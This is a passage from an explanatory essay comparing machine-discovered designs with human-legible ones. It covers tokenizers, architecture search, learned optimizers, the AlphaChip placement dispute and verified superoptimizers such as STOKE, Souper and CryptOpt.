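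Removing the chemical rules also caused new errors. Many molecules have left-handed and right-handed forms, and AlphaFold 3 got the handedness wrong in 4.4% of cases in the small-molecule test, even after Abramson and colleagues penalised such errors when ranking its answers. It sometimes placed atoms on top of one another. It also predicted compact structures for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. To reduce this, the team added predictions from an older AlphaFold model to the training data, because that model showed such regions as long loose ribbons. This brought back some of the older model's behaviour through the data, much as Brooks had argued.

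Comparing the versions does not isolate the effect of the built-in geometry, because the developers changed many things at once. A better clue is their observation that removing most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's final stage affected its accuracy only modestly. The built-in geometry had apparently helped little with proteins, and it was awkward to extend to other molecules.

AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 are both illegible, but engineers gave up a few guarantees in moving to the newer version. They could prove from AlphaFold 2's equations that rotating a molecule would not change its predicted shape. AlphaFold 3 has to learn this from randomly rotated molecules, so engineers can only test how well it has learned it.

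### Bytes against tokenizers

A language model usually receives text through a tokenizer, a program that splits the text into common words and parts of words. The standard method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes (one byte is one letter in ordinary English text). It repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new unit until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, often tens of thousands of units. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) points out that developers build the tokenizer before they train the language model, and that training does not change it.

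Engineers can understand a language model's tokenizer even though the model as a whole resists understanding. They can list the tokenizer's vocabulary and predict exactly how it will split a sentence. It is only partly hand-built, since people choose the procedure but word statistics determine the units. Still, Sutton's argument suggests that a model reading raw bytes should eventually do better, because it can learn its own units.

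Lee, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling*, tested this with models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. Some were ordinary models, which predict text from left to right, and others were masked diffusion models, which fill in missing pieces in any order. The researchers measured accuracy in bits per byte, where lower is better, and compared how much computation each type needed to reach the same score.

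| Type of model | Bits per byte | Computation needed with bytes, relative to tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 1.0 | 7.9 times |
| Left to right | 0.8 | 2.3 times |
| Masked diffusion | 1.2 | 34.3 times |
| Masked diffusion | 1.0 | 20.5 times (projected) |

For left-to-right models, the lines converge, as Sutton's argument predicts, but do not cross within the range tested. Lee and colleagues estimate that they will meet at about 1.3 × 10²² operations, 6.5 times the largest amount tested. For masked diffusion models, the estimate is about 210,000 times the largest amount, which is much too far to extrapolate reliably. A hand-chosen component can therefore be nearly obsolete for one method and still very valuable for another.

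Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, found that their byte models predicted text better than models with tokenizers when both had the same number of parameters, but always worse when both used the same amount of training computation. A byte model takes about four times as many steps to read a given text, so it does more computation with the same parameters. When the researchers made the tokenized models pass text through their layers four times, most of the byte models' advantage disappeared.

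Byte models had a much clearer advantage on tasks that involve the letters inside words. On one such test, the byte model with one billion parameters scored 99.6%, against 76.4% for the tokenized one. On broader tests, *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* reports mixed results for models with 350 million parameters. It also describes how a faulty test can reverse the result. One tokenized model scored 0.600 bits per byte on computer code under matched conditions. On passages longer than any it had seen in training, its score worsened to 0.843, and the byte model appeared to win.

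Some of the strongest challengers to the tokenizer group bytes into larger units inside the model. The Byte Latent Transformer starts a new group where the next byte is hard to predict, and *Entropy-Driven Pre-Tokenization for Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) says it matches tokenized models at eight billion parameters. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) describes a model that learns the boundaries along with everything else and improves especially on Chinese, computer code and DNA. People still chose to have these models divide text into units, but where each unit begins is learned from data. Byte-pair encoding was still the standard choice in 2026, according to *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026).

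Even plain byte models appear to learn something like tokens. Lee and colleagues found that their model was most uncertain at the start of a token. Given one byte that begins a token and one that doesn't, this uncertainty alone would identify the first about 83% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that a model copying text focused its attention near the ends of words, even with the spaces removed. An engineer who gives up the tokenizer can therefore recover some of its structure by studying the model, but no longer has a list that determines exactly where every boundary will fall.

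On this evidence, a model with a readable tokenizer does as well or almost as well on general text as one without, given equal computation, but much worse on spelling. The tokenizer is only one small component, and the rest of the model is equally hard to understand with or without it.

### Whether language models fit the lesson

Many people have used Sutton's essay to justify building ever larger language models. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) distinguishes his argument from the popular belief that scale is all a developer needs. Sutton has said that researchers need "fancy algorithms", provided those algorithms can use more computation.

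Sutton has also doubted that language models follow the lesson. He told Patel that they use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge, because they learn from text that people wrote. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel replied that a language model could be the starting point for such a system. Sutton agreed that this was possible in principle, but said that researchers who start from human knowledge have always become locked into it.

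In July 2026 Sutton left his previous company to found Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, a former student. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes Sutton calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". In a later Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called language models a positive example of the lesson because they improved enormously by absorbing the internet, and a negative one because the internet is finite.

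The interviewers asked whether artificial training data could remove that limit. Sutton called this "a big mistake", and Javed argued that human experts would still have to decide which data were good. When one interviewer pointed to self-driving companies that train mostly in simulation, Javed answered that engineers had to keep correcting the simulator. Brooks made a similar objection, that people supply knowledge through the data, but he wanted to give those people credit, while Sutton and Javed want to remove them from the process.

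If a language model can count as an example of either side, the lesson gives little guidance on choosing a method now. Continued progress would show the power of computation, and a plateau would show the limits of human knowledge. A clearer test would be whether a system trained only on its own experience could overtake a language model on the same tasks with the same total computation. Sutton cannot yet run that test with his own design. He told a conference in Shanghai that the design could not yet be built, according to the Chinese news report *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026).

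Such a system would probably be harder to understand than a language model. Its weights would keep changing while it was in use, so an engineer's explanation of how it worked could go out of date even if no one had changed the design.

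## The case that fair comparisons remove most of the gap

In the tokenizer experiments, most of the byte models' advantage disappeared once the tokenized models did a similar amount of computation. Some researchers expect most reported gaps between machine-made and human designs to shrink in the same way. They think a gap often reflects how much each side tuned its design, which training methods each side used, and what options people had prepared for the search. The best evidence for this view comes from fields where other researchers repeated the comparison.

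### How architecture search works

A neural network's architecture is the set of operations it performs and the connections between them. Neural architecture search automates the search for one. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018) divide it into three parts in *Neural Architecture Search*. The search space is the set of architectures the program may propose. The search strategy determines which to try next, for example by mutating good candidates. Performance estimation scores each candidate, usually by its accuracy after some training.

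Whole networks have too many possible designs to search, so researchers usually fix the overall plan by hand and let the program design only a small block, or cell, that the network repeats. In the widely used method DARTS, the program chooses how the points inside a cell connect and which of eight operations, such as a small convolution, each connection uses.

The first search programs trained every candidate network in full. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) reports that the search took 2,000 GPU-days for the network NASNet-A and 3,150 for AmoebaNet-B, where a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories, these networks mislabelled 2.65% and 2.55% of the test images. Shake-Shake, which people designed, mislabelled 2.56%, but it had 26.2 million weights,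 against 3.3 million for NASNet-A and 2.8 million for AmoebaNet-B. On these figures, the searched networks were about as accurate as the human-designed one and much smaller.

### Random search as a control

To test how much the search strategy contributed, Li and Talwalkar kept DARTS's search space and final training but chose architectures at random.

In the simpler method, the program trained many random architectures for a short time, kept the best quarter, trained that quarter for four times as long, and repeated the process. The second method used a shortcut from DARTS, in which all candidates share one set of weights. The program trained these weights by activating a different random architecture for each small batch of data, then used them to score thousands of random architectures with little computation. It retrained the best ones from scratch.

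One test was predicting the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the text, so lower is better.

| Architecture | How people or programs found it | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline from the DARTS paper | Best of 8 random architectures | 59.4 |
| ENAS | Reinforcement learning | 56.3 as published, 58.6 when other researchers retrained it |
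| DARTS | Following the slope of the score | 55.7 |
| Random search, early stopping | Best of more than 300 random architectures | 56.4 |
| Random search, shared weights | Random choice | 55.5 in one run, 56.5 in another |
| LSTM | Human design | 57.3 |
| The same LSTM with tuned settings | Human design | 56.3 |
| LSTM with a better output layer | Human design | 54.4 |

DARTS led the original random baseline by 3.7 points. When Li and Talwalkar gave random search the same two GPU-days as DARTS, the lead fell to 0.7 points. Random search with shared weights finished slightly ahead of DARTS in one run and behind it in the other.

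The LSTM results are better evidence of how much performance engineers lose by choosing a design they can understand, because a randomly chosen cell is no easier to explain than one from a sophisticated search. The LSTM dates from the 1990s, and engineers can say what each of its gates is for. Tuning alone made one LSTM as good as the published ENAS result, and another with a better output layer beat every searched cell. However, Li and Talwalkar expected their own cell to improve with that output layer too, so the LSTM's score of 54.4 does not prove that it is the better cell.

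On CIFAR-10, DARTS kept a small lead, with an average error of 2.76%, compared with 2.92% over six runs of random search with shared weights. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers on new search methods from leading conferences. None came with everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

### Search spaces and training recipes

If random choice does almost as well as search, most of the options must already be good. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) reports that Yu, Sciuto and colleagues had earlier studied the search phase of DARTS and two other methods. They found that experts had engineered all three search spaces so well that any randomly selected architecture performed very well.

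Yang and colleagues tested eight methods on five sets of images. For each combination, they drew eight random architectures from the method's own search space, ran the search eight times to get eight more, and trained all sixteen with the same recipe. If Aₛ is the average accuracy of the searched architectures and Aᵣ that of the random ones, the relative improvement is

RI = 100 × (Aₛ − Aᵣ) / Aᵣ.

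In 13 of the 40 combinations, the search did worse than an average random choice. The mean gain over all 40 was about 0.14%. Only PDARTS beat the average random choice on all five sets.

They then trained eight random DARTS architectures with a range of recipes. The simplest recipe used no special tricks, while the fullest altered the training images, randomly switched off paths in the network, widened the network and went through the data 1,500 times instead of 600. On CIFAR-10, the fullest recipe was more than three percentage points more accurate than the simplest, and the largest gain from any search was 0.69 points.

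A reported gap can combine all of these effects. Let H be the accuracy of a hand-designed network with its original recipe, and H′ its accuracy with the newer one. Then

Aₛ − H = (H′ − H) + (Aᵣ − H′) + (Aₛ − Aᵣ).

The first bracket is the gain from the recipe, the second the gain from the search space, and the third the gain from the search itself. A paper that compares a new network with an old published figure reports only the total. Retraining the older network with the new recipe removes the first bracket. Yang and colleagues saw similar effects when they applied their recipes to ResNet-50, a popular human design from the mid-2010s.

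These results come from a narrow search space. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random DARTS architectures, and even the worst reached 96.18% accuracy, compared with 97.56% for the best. Replacing the operations with a deliberately poorer set lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points on average. No search can gain much within this space because nearly all its architectures score about the same, but a better design might lie outside it.

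In *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019) explored a wider range of connections by choosing them at random. According to *Application of discrete Ricci curvature in pruning randomly wired neural networks* (2025), a program generates a random graph of 32 points, numbers them, and sends data along each link from the lower-numbered point to the higher. Three such graphs in a row form the main body of the network. On ImageNet, a large image-recognition test, these networks reached 79% accuracy, compared with 77% for ResNet-50, according to *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023).

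This result supports the first view less than it first seems to. Nobody can say what any one link in a random graph is for, and the random layout still beat a hand-designed one, but no search had selected those links for their performance. If many random wirings do equally well, the exact wiring matters little, and an engineer could probably replace it with a regular pattern and lose little performance. The two percentages also leave unclear whether both networks were trained the same way.

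Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Network Design Spaces*, found such a regular pattern. Instead of looking for a single best network, they compared whole populations of networks to see what the good ones had in common. Much of the answer was a simple rule for width, the number of channels in each block of the network. In outline, the width of block j is

uⱼ = w₀ + a × j,

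rounded so that neighbouring blocks can share a width. The starting width w₀ and the slope a are numbers that the designer chooses.

With comparable training settings and similar amounts of computation, the resulting RegNet models beat EfficientNet, a popular family whose basic layout came from architecture search. They also ran up to five times faster on graphics processors. In this case the better layout was also one that people could understand, although the researchers needed an automatic survey of many networks to find the rule behind it. The rule explains only the layout, not the trained weights, which remain as hard to understand as those of any other network.

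### VeLO and other learned optimizers

An optimizer is a rule for adjusting a network's weights during training. The simplest is w ← w − η∇L(w). Adam, the most common hand-designed improvement on it, adjusts the step for each weight using running averages of recent slopes and their squares. Engineers still have to choose settings such as the learning rate, η, and the result depends heavily on how well they tune them.

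*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) replaced the whole rule with a learned one. A tiny neural network, with two layers of four units, takes the recent slopes for a weight and outputs the change to make. A larger network tracks each group of weights, the overall error and the time remaining, and sets the tiny network's weights accordingly. The researchers trained VeLO by using slightly altered versions of it to train huge numbers of small models, then shifting it towards the versions whose models ended with a lower error. This took about 4,000 TPU-months, or 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for a month.

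Metz and colleagues say that learned optimizers are often "even more inscrutable" than hand-designed ones. VeLO's step sizes can differ by a factor of a million between groups of weights in the same model. But it also learned to increase its steps early in training and shrink them towards the end, as engineers often do by hand.

On 83 small test tasks, VeLO beat Adam every time when the researchers tuned only Adam's learning rate. On about half of the tasks, Adam needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same error. A variant of Adam with 1,000 tuning trials per task did much better, but a single run of VeLO still beat it on more than 85% of the tasks. These tasks resembled the ones VeLO had trained on. VeLO fell behind on models with more than about 500 million weights, on runs longer than 200,000 steps and on reinforcement learning.

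Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, independently tested VeLO on four tasks from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes benchmarks. Their main comparison used five hand-designed optimizers at default settings, which should have favoured VeLO. They scored each optimizer on how quickly it reached a target, with a score of 1 for being fastest on every task. For targets on the training data, Adam scored 1.00 and VeLO 0.19. For targets on new data, VeLO scored 0.71 and the best hand-designed optimizer 0.49.

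VeLO therefore did worse on training error, the measure it was trained to reduce, but better on new data, which usually matters more to users. Rezk and colleagues suggest that its weaker fit to the training data may have kept it from memorising details that do not carry over to new data.

Tuning reverses the second result on ImageNet. Runs with tuned settings, listed in an appendix, reached 77.5% accuracy on new images in the time allowed, compared with 72.9% for VeLO and 71.4% for the best default optimizer. On two other tasks, the tuned runs and VeLO were almost level. On the fourth task, predicting the properties of molecules, the tuned settings scored higher, but two of the three runs were unstable.

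Tuning takes many runs, however, and VeLO is meant to need only one, so which optimizer wins a fair comparison depends on whether the tuning runs count. VeLO's users still have to state in advance how many steps the training will take, and Rezk and colleagues found that this number could decide whether VeLO reached a target at all.

Unequal tuning also inflates claims about human designs. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen and Hall, 2025) re-examined optimizers claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, a standard variant of Adam. With every optimizer carefully tuned, the fastest were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million weights and only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion.

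A newer learned optimizer, Celo2, has done better than VeLO on large models. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained it in 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks with images of 8 by 8 pixels. They left the learning rate to the user and added several hand-designed parts, including one from Muon, a recent human-designed optimizer. With seven learning rates tried for each, Celo2 beat AdamW, the usual baseline, on a language model with 1.3 billion weights, a million times larger than its training tasks. Moudgil and colleagues describe it only as competitive with Muon, so on this evidence insisting on an optimizer that people understand would sacrifice little performance.

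### The dispute over chip placement

Chip designers have to position large blocks such as memories, known as macros, among millions of much smaller cells. In 2021 a team at Google reported in *Nature* that a reinforcement-learning program could produce layouts in under six hours that matched or beat human ones on all key measures. The program, later named AlphaChip, divides the chip into a grid and places one macro at a time. A second program then arranges groups of small cells around the macros, and AlphaChip earns a higher reward for a lower cost. In the tests that other researchers later ran, this was

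cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion.

The cost stands in for properties of the finished chip, such as power and speed, which take much longer to calculate.

A 2022 study inside Google concluded that simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, did better when properly implemented. Annealing makes random changes to a layout, such as swapping two macros. It keeps the improvements and some changes for the worse, but fewer of those as time passes, which helps it avoid getting stuck early. A group at the University of California, San Diego, reached similar conclusions in 2023.

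Google's researchers replied in 2024 with an addendum to the original paper and a rebuttal. They objected that the San Diego group had not pre-trained AlphaChip on other designs, had used too little computing power, had perhaps stopped training too early, and had tested older manufacturing technologies. They also said that Google had used AlphaChip in production on blocks with more than 500 macros.

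*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), which the San Diego group revised for a peer-reviewed journal in late 2025, addressed these objections. The group used Google's own pre-trained model, doubled the recommended number of training rounds and added tests with 7-nanometre technology. On the one design that Google had made public, the group's AlphaChip runs reached a cost of 0.761, lower and therefore better than the 0.787 in Google's published results, so the group had apparently trained it properly. Annealing did better still, with a cost of 0.750.

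They then compared the methods on three designs in each of three manufacturing technologies. Annealing achieved the lowest cost in six of the nine cases and AlphaChip in the other three. Annealing also produced shorter wiring than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven cases. Timing results, which measure how far signals miss their deadlines, were more even. AlphaChip did better than annealing in five cases according to the published table, or six according to the text. For one design, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours and annealing about 900.

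Cheng and colleagues also found that the cost poorly predicted the quality of the finished chip. They ranked 30 good layouts of one design by cost and by several final measures. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the agreement with the cost ranking was 0.40 for wire length but only 0.05 and 0.09 for the two timing measures. A program could therefore lower the cost a great deal without making the chip faster.

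Most of this dispute compares one automatic search with another. Nobody can explain the position of each macro in an annealed layout either, so annealing's success does not show that legible designs are competitive. The human layouts are better evidence on that question. On the larger designs, experts beat the pre-trained AlphaChip on the final measures in five of six cases, and they spent less than 12 hours on each. A commercial program from Cadence produced shorter wiring than the experts in all nine cases, but the experts had better total timing in seven. This difference seems to reflect a trade-off between wiring length and timing more than a clear loss from relying on people.

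Google's original chip designs are still private, so nobody outside the company can repeat the 2021 comparison. Cheng and Kahng co-wrote RePlAce, one of the placement programs that Google reported beating, but they have published their own code and data, and others have reproduced their annealing results. Google could settle much of the dispute by releasing the original designs or by running AlphaChip on the public ones and reporting the final measures.

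Some newer work on placement draws more on human practice. *Reinforcement Learning Policy as Macro Regulator Rather than Macro Placer* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses reinforcement learning to adjust an existing layout and rewards regularity, which chip companies value. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) proposes learning the reward from expert layouts.

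### Learned designs that kept their lead

Some gaps remain when the baseline is strong. Stockfish's network was about 90 Elo stronger than an evaluation that people had tuned for years, and several of the simulated gravitational-wave detectors beat a version of Voyager tuned for the same frequencies.

Another case is the update rule that a reinforcement-learning program uses to turn its experience into better behaviour. Human-designed rules often judge actions by predicting the value of a situation, meaning the total reward that should follow from it. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that learned both what to predict and how to use the predictions, and came up with its own alternative to value. The researchers had trained the rule only in toy environments, but it also worked to some extent on Atari video games.

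In 2025 Oh and a larger team published a much stronger learned rule, DiscoRL, in *Nature*. It beat the leading hand-designed rules on Atari games and also beat several strong algorithms on tests it had not trained on. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), DiscoRL's network produces targets for the program's choice of action, predictions of value and some other internal quantities. Engineers know what the first two are for, but nobody assigned a meaning to the others.

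DiscoRL is better evidence than anything from architecture search that using only designs people understand sacrifices performance, because researchers had worked on hand-designed rules for decades and DiscoRL's advantage extended to new tests. The search space may explain why DiscoRL differs from architecture search. DARTS could only rearrange a few operations already known to be good, while a neural network can represent update rules that nobody has thought of writing. DiscoRL still does not show how much performance is lost, since a researcher who worked out what the extra quantities do might write a simpler rule that keeps most of the gain.

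### Searches in 2025 and 2026

Recent architecture searches have often produced simple winners. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Liquid AI designed a family of small language models for devices with limited speed and memory. The search tested candidates on real hardware, and its options included elaborate layers that combine several ways of carrying information across a long text. The winning design left out most of these and is easy to explain. The majority of its layers are short convolutions, which mix each word with a few neighbours, and a small number are attention layers, which can draw on the whole text.

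*LLMForge* (2026) reports searches for language models on four types of hardware. Each search favoured a different layout, and the researchers could trace the differences to bottlenecks in the hardware. For example, where a chip had to reload stored data for every new word, the winning design stored less data and had larger layers elsewhere, whose weights the chip could reuse.

Language models now run some of these searches. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), AI agents test up to 160 architectures and produce a design with interchangeable parts. A conventional search then tests up to 160 combinations of those parts. The researchers exclude the agents' design from the second stage's reported result so that the search doesn't get credit for that design if it finds nothing better. The tasks include some that few architectures are designed for, such as predicting the result of a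 chess game from the board.

*LLM-NAS* (2025) reports a search that needs only about 120 calls to a language model. On its own, the model tends to propose a limited range of designs, so the researchers divide the search space by complexity and make the model explore each part. *LLM-Guided Neural Architecture Search for Robust Co-Design of Physical Neural Networks* (2026) covers networks built from physical components, such as optical ones. When the researchers removed a description of the hardware from the prompt, accuracy fell for the stronger language models, which suggests that the human knowledge in the prompt still helped in this case.

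The winning designs from Liquid AI and *LLMForge* use familiar operations in new proportions. This is encouraging for anyone who wants designs people can understand, but it happened partly because people filled the search spaces with familiar operations and because language models have learned from published human designs.

### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison gives human and machine-made designs the same tuning budget, counting the effort that went into developing the search method. Yang and colleagues found that none of the methods they tested had a reported figure for how long its developers spent tuning it. Li and Talwalkar suggest reporting how many times more computation random search would need to match a new method, which would express the new method's benefit as computation saved.

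The designs should also come from the same search space and use the same training recipe, unless the comparison measures the effects of those separately. *LLMForge* separates such effects by changing one component at a time. Its full method scored 1.05 on a measure of the trade-offs between several goals. Replacing the directed search with random choice lowered the score by 0.08, to 0.97, and restricting the search space lowered it by 0.03, to 1.02.

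Held-out tasks, which are not used in the search or the tuning, show whether a design works well in general. Yang and colleagues tested methods whose settings had been tuned for CIFAR-10, and the results varied more on other images. *Celo* (2025), which describes the predecessor of Celo2, reports testing it on 17 tasks unlike those it was trained on. The test compared it with 15 hand-designed optimizers, and also with a version of Adam that was given 1,000 tuning trials.

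A single run can mislead. When Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on one chip, the total timing shortfall varied almost sixfold. Ranking designs after too little training can also mislead. Li and Talwalkar ran DARTS four times, and the architecture that ranked first after 100 passes through the data ranked last after 600.

A comparison that meets all these conditions can show how much a search adds, but it can show how much performance is lost by requiring a design to be understandable only if it includes a strong design that engineers can explain. Random search cannot provide one. It would have to come from an engineer, or from a search restricted to explainable designs, with the same budget as the unrestricted search. Radosavovic and colleagues came closest to this when they used automatic experiments to improve a simple family of networks and then compared it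 with EfficientNet under similar training.

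## The case that checking a design can replace understanding it

Suppose a machine's design keeps a real lead over every legible one. Engineers may still be able to use it safely without understanding it, if they can state exactly what it must do and then test or prove that it does. The best evidence for this view comes from computer code. A short program has exact inputs and outputs, and programmers often already have a slower version that does the same job. They then need to know only whether the two programs always give the same answer. If P is the old program, P′ the new one and X the set of all possible inputs, the two are equivalent when

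P′(x) = P(x) for every x in X.

No general procedure can decide this for every pair of programs, but computers can decide it for many short ones.

### From quick tests to solver proofs

A compiler translates human-written code into a processor's instructions. It speeds up those instructions using rules its developers wrote, so it can miss a faster version that the rules don't produce. A superoptimizer instead searches for the shortest or fastest sequence of instructions that does the same job.

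*Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) described a program that tried every sequence of instructions from a chosen list, starting with the shortest. One of its targets was the sign function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. A standard compiler produced nine instructions for this function. Massalin estimated that most programmers would need eight and clever ones six, because they would use conditional jumps, which send the processor to a different part of the program depending on a comparison.

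The superoptimizer found a version with four instructions and no jumps. It uses two registers (small storage slots in the processor) and a carry bit, which records whether the last calculation overflowed. The first register initially holds the input, x.

1. Add the first register to itself. This moves the sign of x into the carry bit.
2. Subtract the second register and the carry from the second register. Whatever it held before, it now holds minus the carry.
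3. Negate the first register. This sets the carry to 1 unless x was zero.
4. Double the second register and add the carry.

| | x negative | x zero | x positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry after step 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second register after step 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry after step 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second register after step 4 | −2 + 1 = −1 | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Massalin called the logic "really convoluted" but explained it in one paragraph. The first two steps also appear in the superoptimizer's program for absolute values, where they extract the sign of a number. Massalin hoped to compile a list of such tricks that programmers could reuse.

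The first version of the superoptimizer compared logical formulas for the old and new programs. This method was exact, but it could check only about 40 candidates a second, which limited it to programs of three instructions. Massalin then switched to quick tests. A candidate for the sign function had to give the right answer for −1,000, 0 and 456, and then for every whole number from −1,024 to 1,024. The superoptimizer could now test 50,000 candidates a second and produce programs of 12 instructions in several hours.

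Those tests covered only about one in two million of the possible 32-bit inputs, so Massalin inspected the surviving programs by hand and never found a wrong one. So in 1987, a person still had to understand a new program before relying on it.

STOKE, which researchers at Stanford University introduced in 2013, can handle longer programs because it does not try every combination. It makes random changes, such as replacing one instruction or swapping two, and gives each version a cost:

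cost = output errors + estimated running time.

It measures the errors by counting the wrong bits in the program's output on a set of tests. If a change raises the cost from c to c*, STOKE still accepts it with probability

exp(−β(c* − c)),

where β is a constant. Larger increases are less likely to survive. The annealing programs for chip placement use the same idea.

A solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, then checks the promising candidates. STOKE uses it to look for a starting state of the processor from which the old and new code would produce different results. If no such state exists, the two are equivalent. If the solver finds one, STOKE adds it to the tests. The solver is too slow to check every candidate. It can check well under 1,000 a second, while STOKE can run at least a million tests a second.

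One of STOKE's best results was for a multiplication routine in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Its 11 instructions ran 1.6 times as fast as code from the compiler gcc at a high optimization setting, and slightly faster than experts' handwritten code. The compiler had split one large multiplication into four smaller ones, while STOKE's version used a single instruction built into the processor. An engineer can understand that improvement, but the proof did not require anyone to.

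*Souper* (Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues, 2017) describes a superoptimizer for LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, in which the solver also helps to generate the new code. Souper works on the form a program takes between source code and machine instructions. The solver finds a replacement that gives the right answer for one input, then looks for an input on which it fails. If there is one, Souper rules out that replacement and tries again. It starts with replacements that need no new instructions, then allows one, and so on.

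In one example, a function adds 3, 2 or 1 to a number if its remainder after division by 4 is 0, 1 or 2, respectively. If the remainder is 3, the function leaves the number unchanged. It then divides the result by 4 and returns the remainder, which is always 3, so Souper replaces the whole calculation with that constant.

When Sasnauskas and colleagues used Souper to compile LLVM's own code, it found about 7,900 different improvements and applied them 85,000 times. The resulting copy of Clang, LLVM's compiler for C and C++, was 4.4% smaller but about 2% slower, and the researchers did not know why. Souper's proofs covered the correctness of the code's results but not its speed.

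Developers at LLVM and Microsoft have also added some of Souper's discoveries to their compilers by hand. *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* (2018) explains that each discovery applies to only one pattern of instructions, with one choice of constants and one size of number. A proof makes the replacement safe to use where Souper found it, but a developer who understands why the replacement works can often write a more general rule.

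### A search that nobody has to trust

A solver is a large program and can contain mistakes. *Souper Results 2* reports that one of Souper's developers found a bug in the solver Z3 by comparing its results with a second solver's. Without that comparison, the team would have had to trace the bug from a wrongly compiled program.

Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues (2023) reduced this risk in *CryptOpt* by proving that their checker was correct. Their system generates code for arithmetic with very large numbers, which much encryption relies on. It starts with any correct version, then repeatedly changes an instruction or the order of the operations. It times each new version on the actual processor and keeps it unless it is slower. The checker then compares the final version with a higher-level description of the same arithmetic. They used Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to show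 that the checker accepts only equivalent code, so a fault in the search can waste time but cannot get a wrong program accepted.

Across ten types of Intel and AMD processor, the verified code was on average 1.74 times as fast as gcc's and 1.40 times as fast as Clang's. Kuepper and colleagues also ran the search on a routine from Bitcoin's cryptography library that experts had already optimized by hand. The search's code was on average only 4% faster than the experts' code, and they could not verify it because they had no matching description for the checker to use.

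The small lead over hand-written code supports the view that most of a reported gap disappears when the comparison is with a strong baseline. Patient experts had already found nearly all the speed that the compilers missed. But experts may have to redo their work for a new processor, while Kuepper and colleagues can rerun the search.

People still have to understand the description of the arithmetic and the definition of what each processor instruction does, because the proof depends on both. If either is wrong, the checker may accept code that gives wrong answers. Both are much easier to study than code that a random search has rearranged.

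### Autotuners and learned compiler decisions

Engineers don't need to check the design a search picks if every option is correct. An autotuner tries many versions of a piece of code on the real machine and keeps the fastest. ATLAS, an autotuner for matrix arithmetic, times different ways of dividing a matrix into blocks. FFTW, which breaks signals down into their frequencies, times different ways of splitting a large calculation into smaller ones. People designed these options to give the same answer, apart from small rounding differences, so a bad choice can only make the program slower.

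*SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) credits AutoTVM with pioneering a search for graphics processors (GPUs) that uses a statistical model to estimate how fast each version of the code will run, so the tool has to time fewer of them. An engineer can read the winning code and say what each part does, but may be unable to say why one block size was a few per cent faster than another.

Compilers can use machine learning in a similar way. A compiler must decide, for example, whether to copy a small function into each place that calls it. Copying avoids the delay of a call but can make the program larger. Google's MLGO project replaces LLVM's hand-written rule for this decision with a neural network. AutoPhase, another system that Wei and colleagues describe, uses reinforcement learning to choose the order in which a compiler applies its transformations.

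Even if nobody can explain a network's choice, the program will still give the right answer as long as the compiler's transformations are correct, because the network decides only when to use them. Wei and colleagues point out that this also limits such systems, since they cannot find improvements outside the transformations that experts have defined.

### AlphaDev and the assembly game

Programs that sort long lists usually split them into shorter ones, so they repeatedly call routines that sort three, four or five items. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues tried to improve these routines with AlphaDev, which adapts the method behind the chess program AlphaZero (*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023).

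"Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning" treats writing a sorting program as a one-player game. Each move adds one instruction, and one wrong instruction can ruin the whole program. After each move, the game runs the unfinished program on a set of test sequences. The reward depends on how closely the output matches the sorted sequences, and on either the program's length or its running time. A neural network suggests instructions and predicts the eventual reward, and these guide the search through future moves much as they do in computer chess.

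The table compares the number of instructions in AlphaDev's routines with the best human versions that Mankowitz and colleagues knew of.

| Routine | AlphaDev | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly three items | 17 | 18 |
| Exactly four items | 28 | 28 |
| Exactly five items | 42 | 46 |
| Up to three items | 21 | 33 |
| Up to four items | 37 | 66 |
| Up to five items | 63 | 115 |

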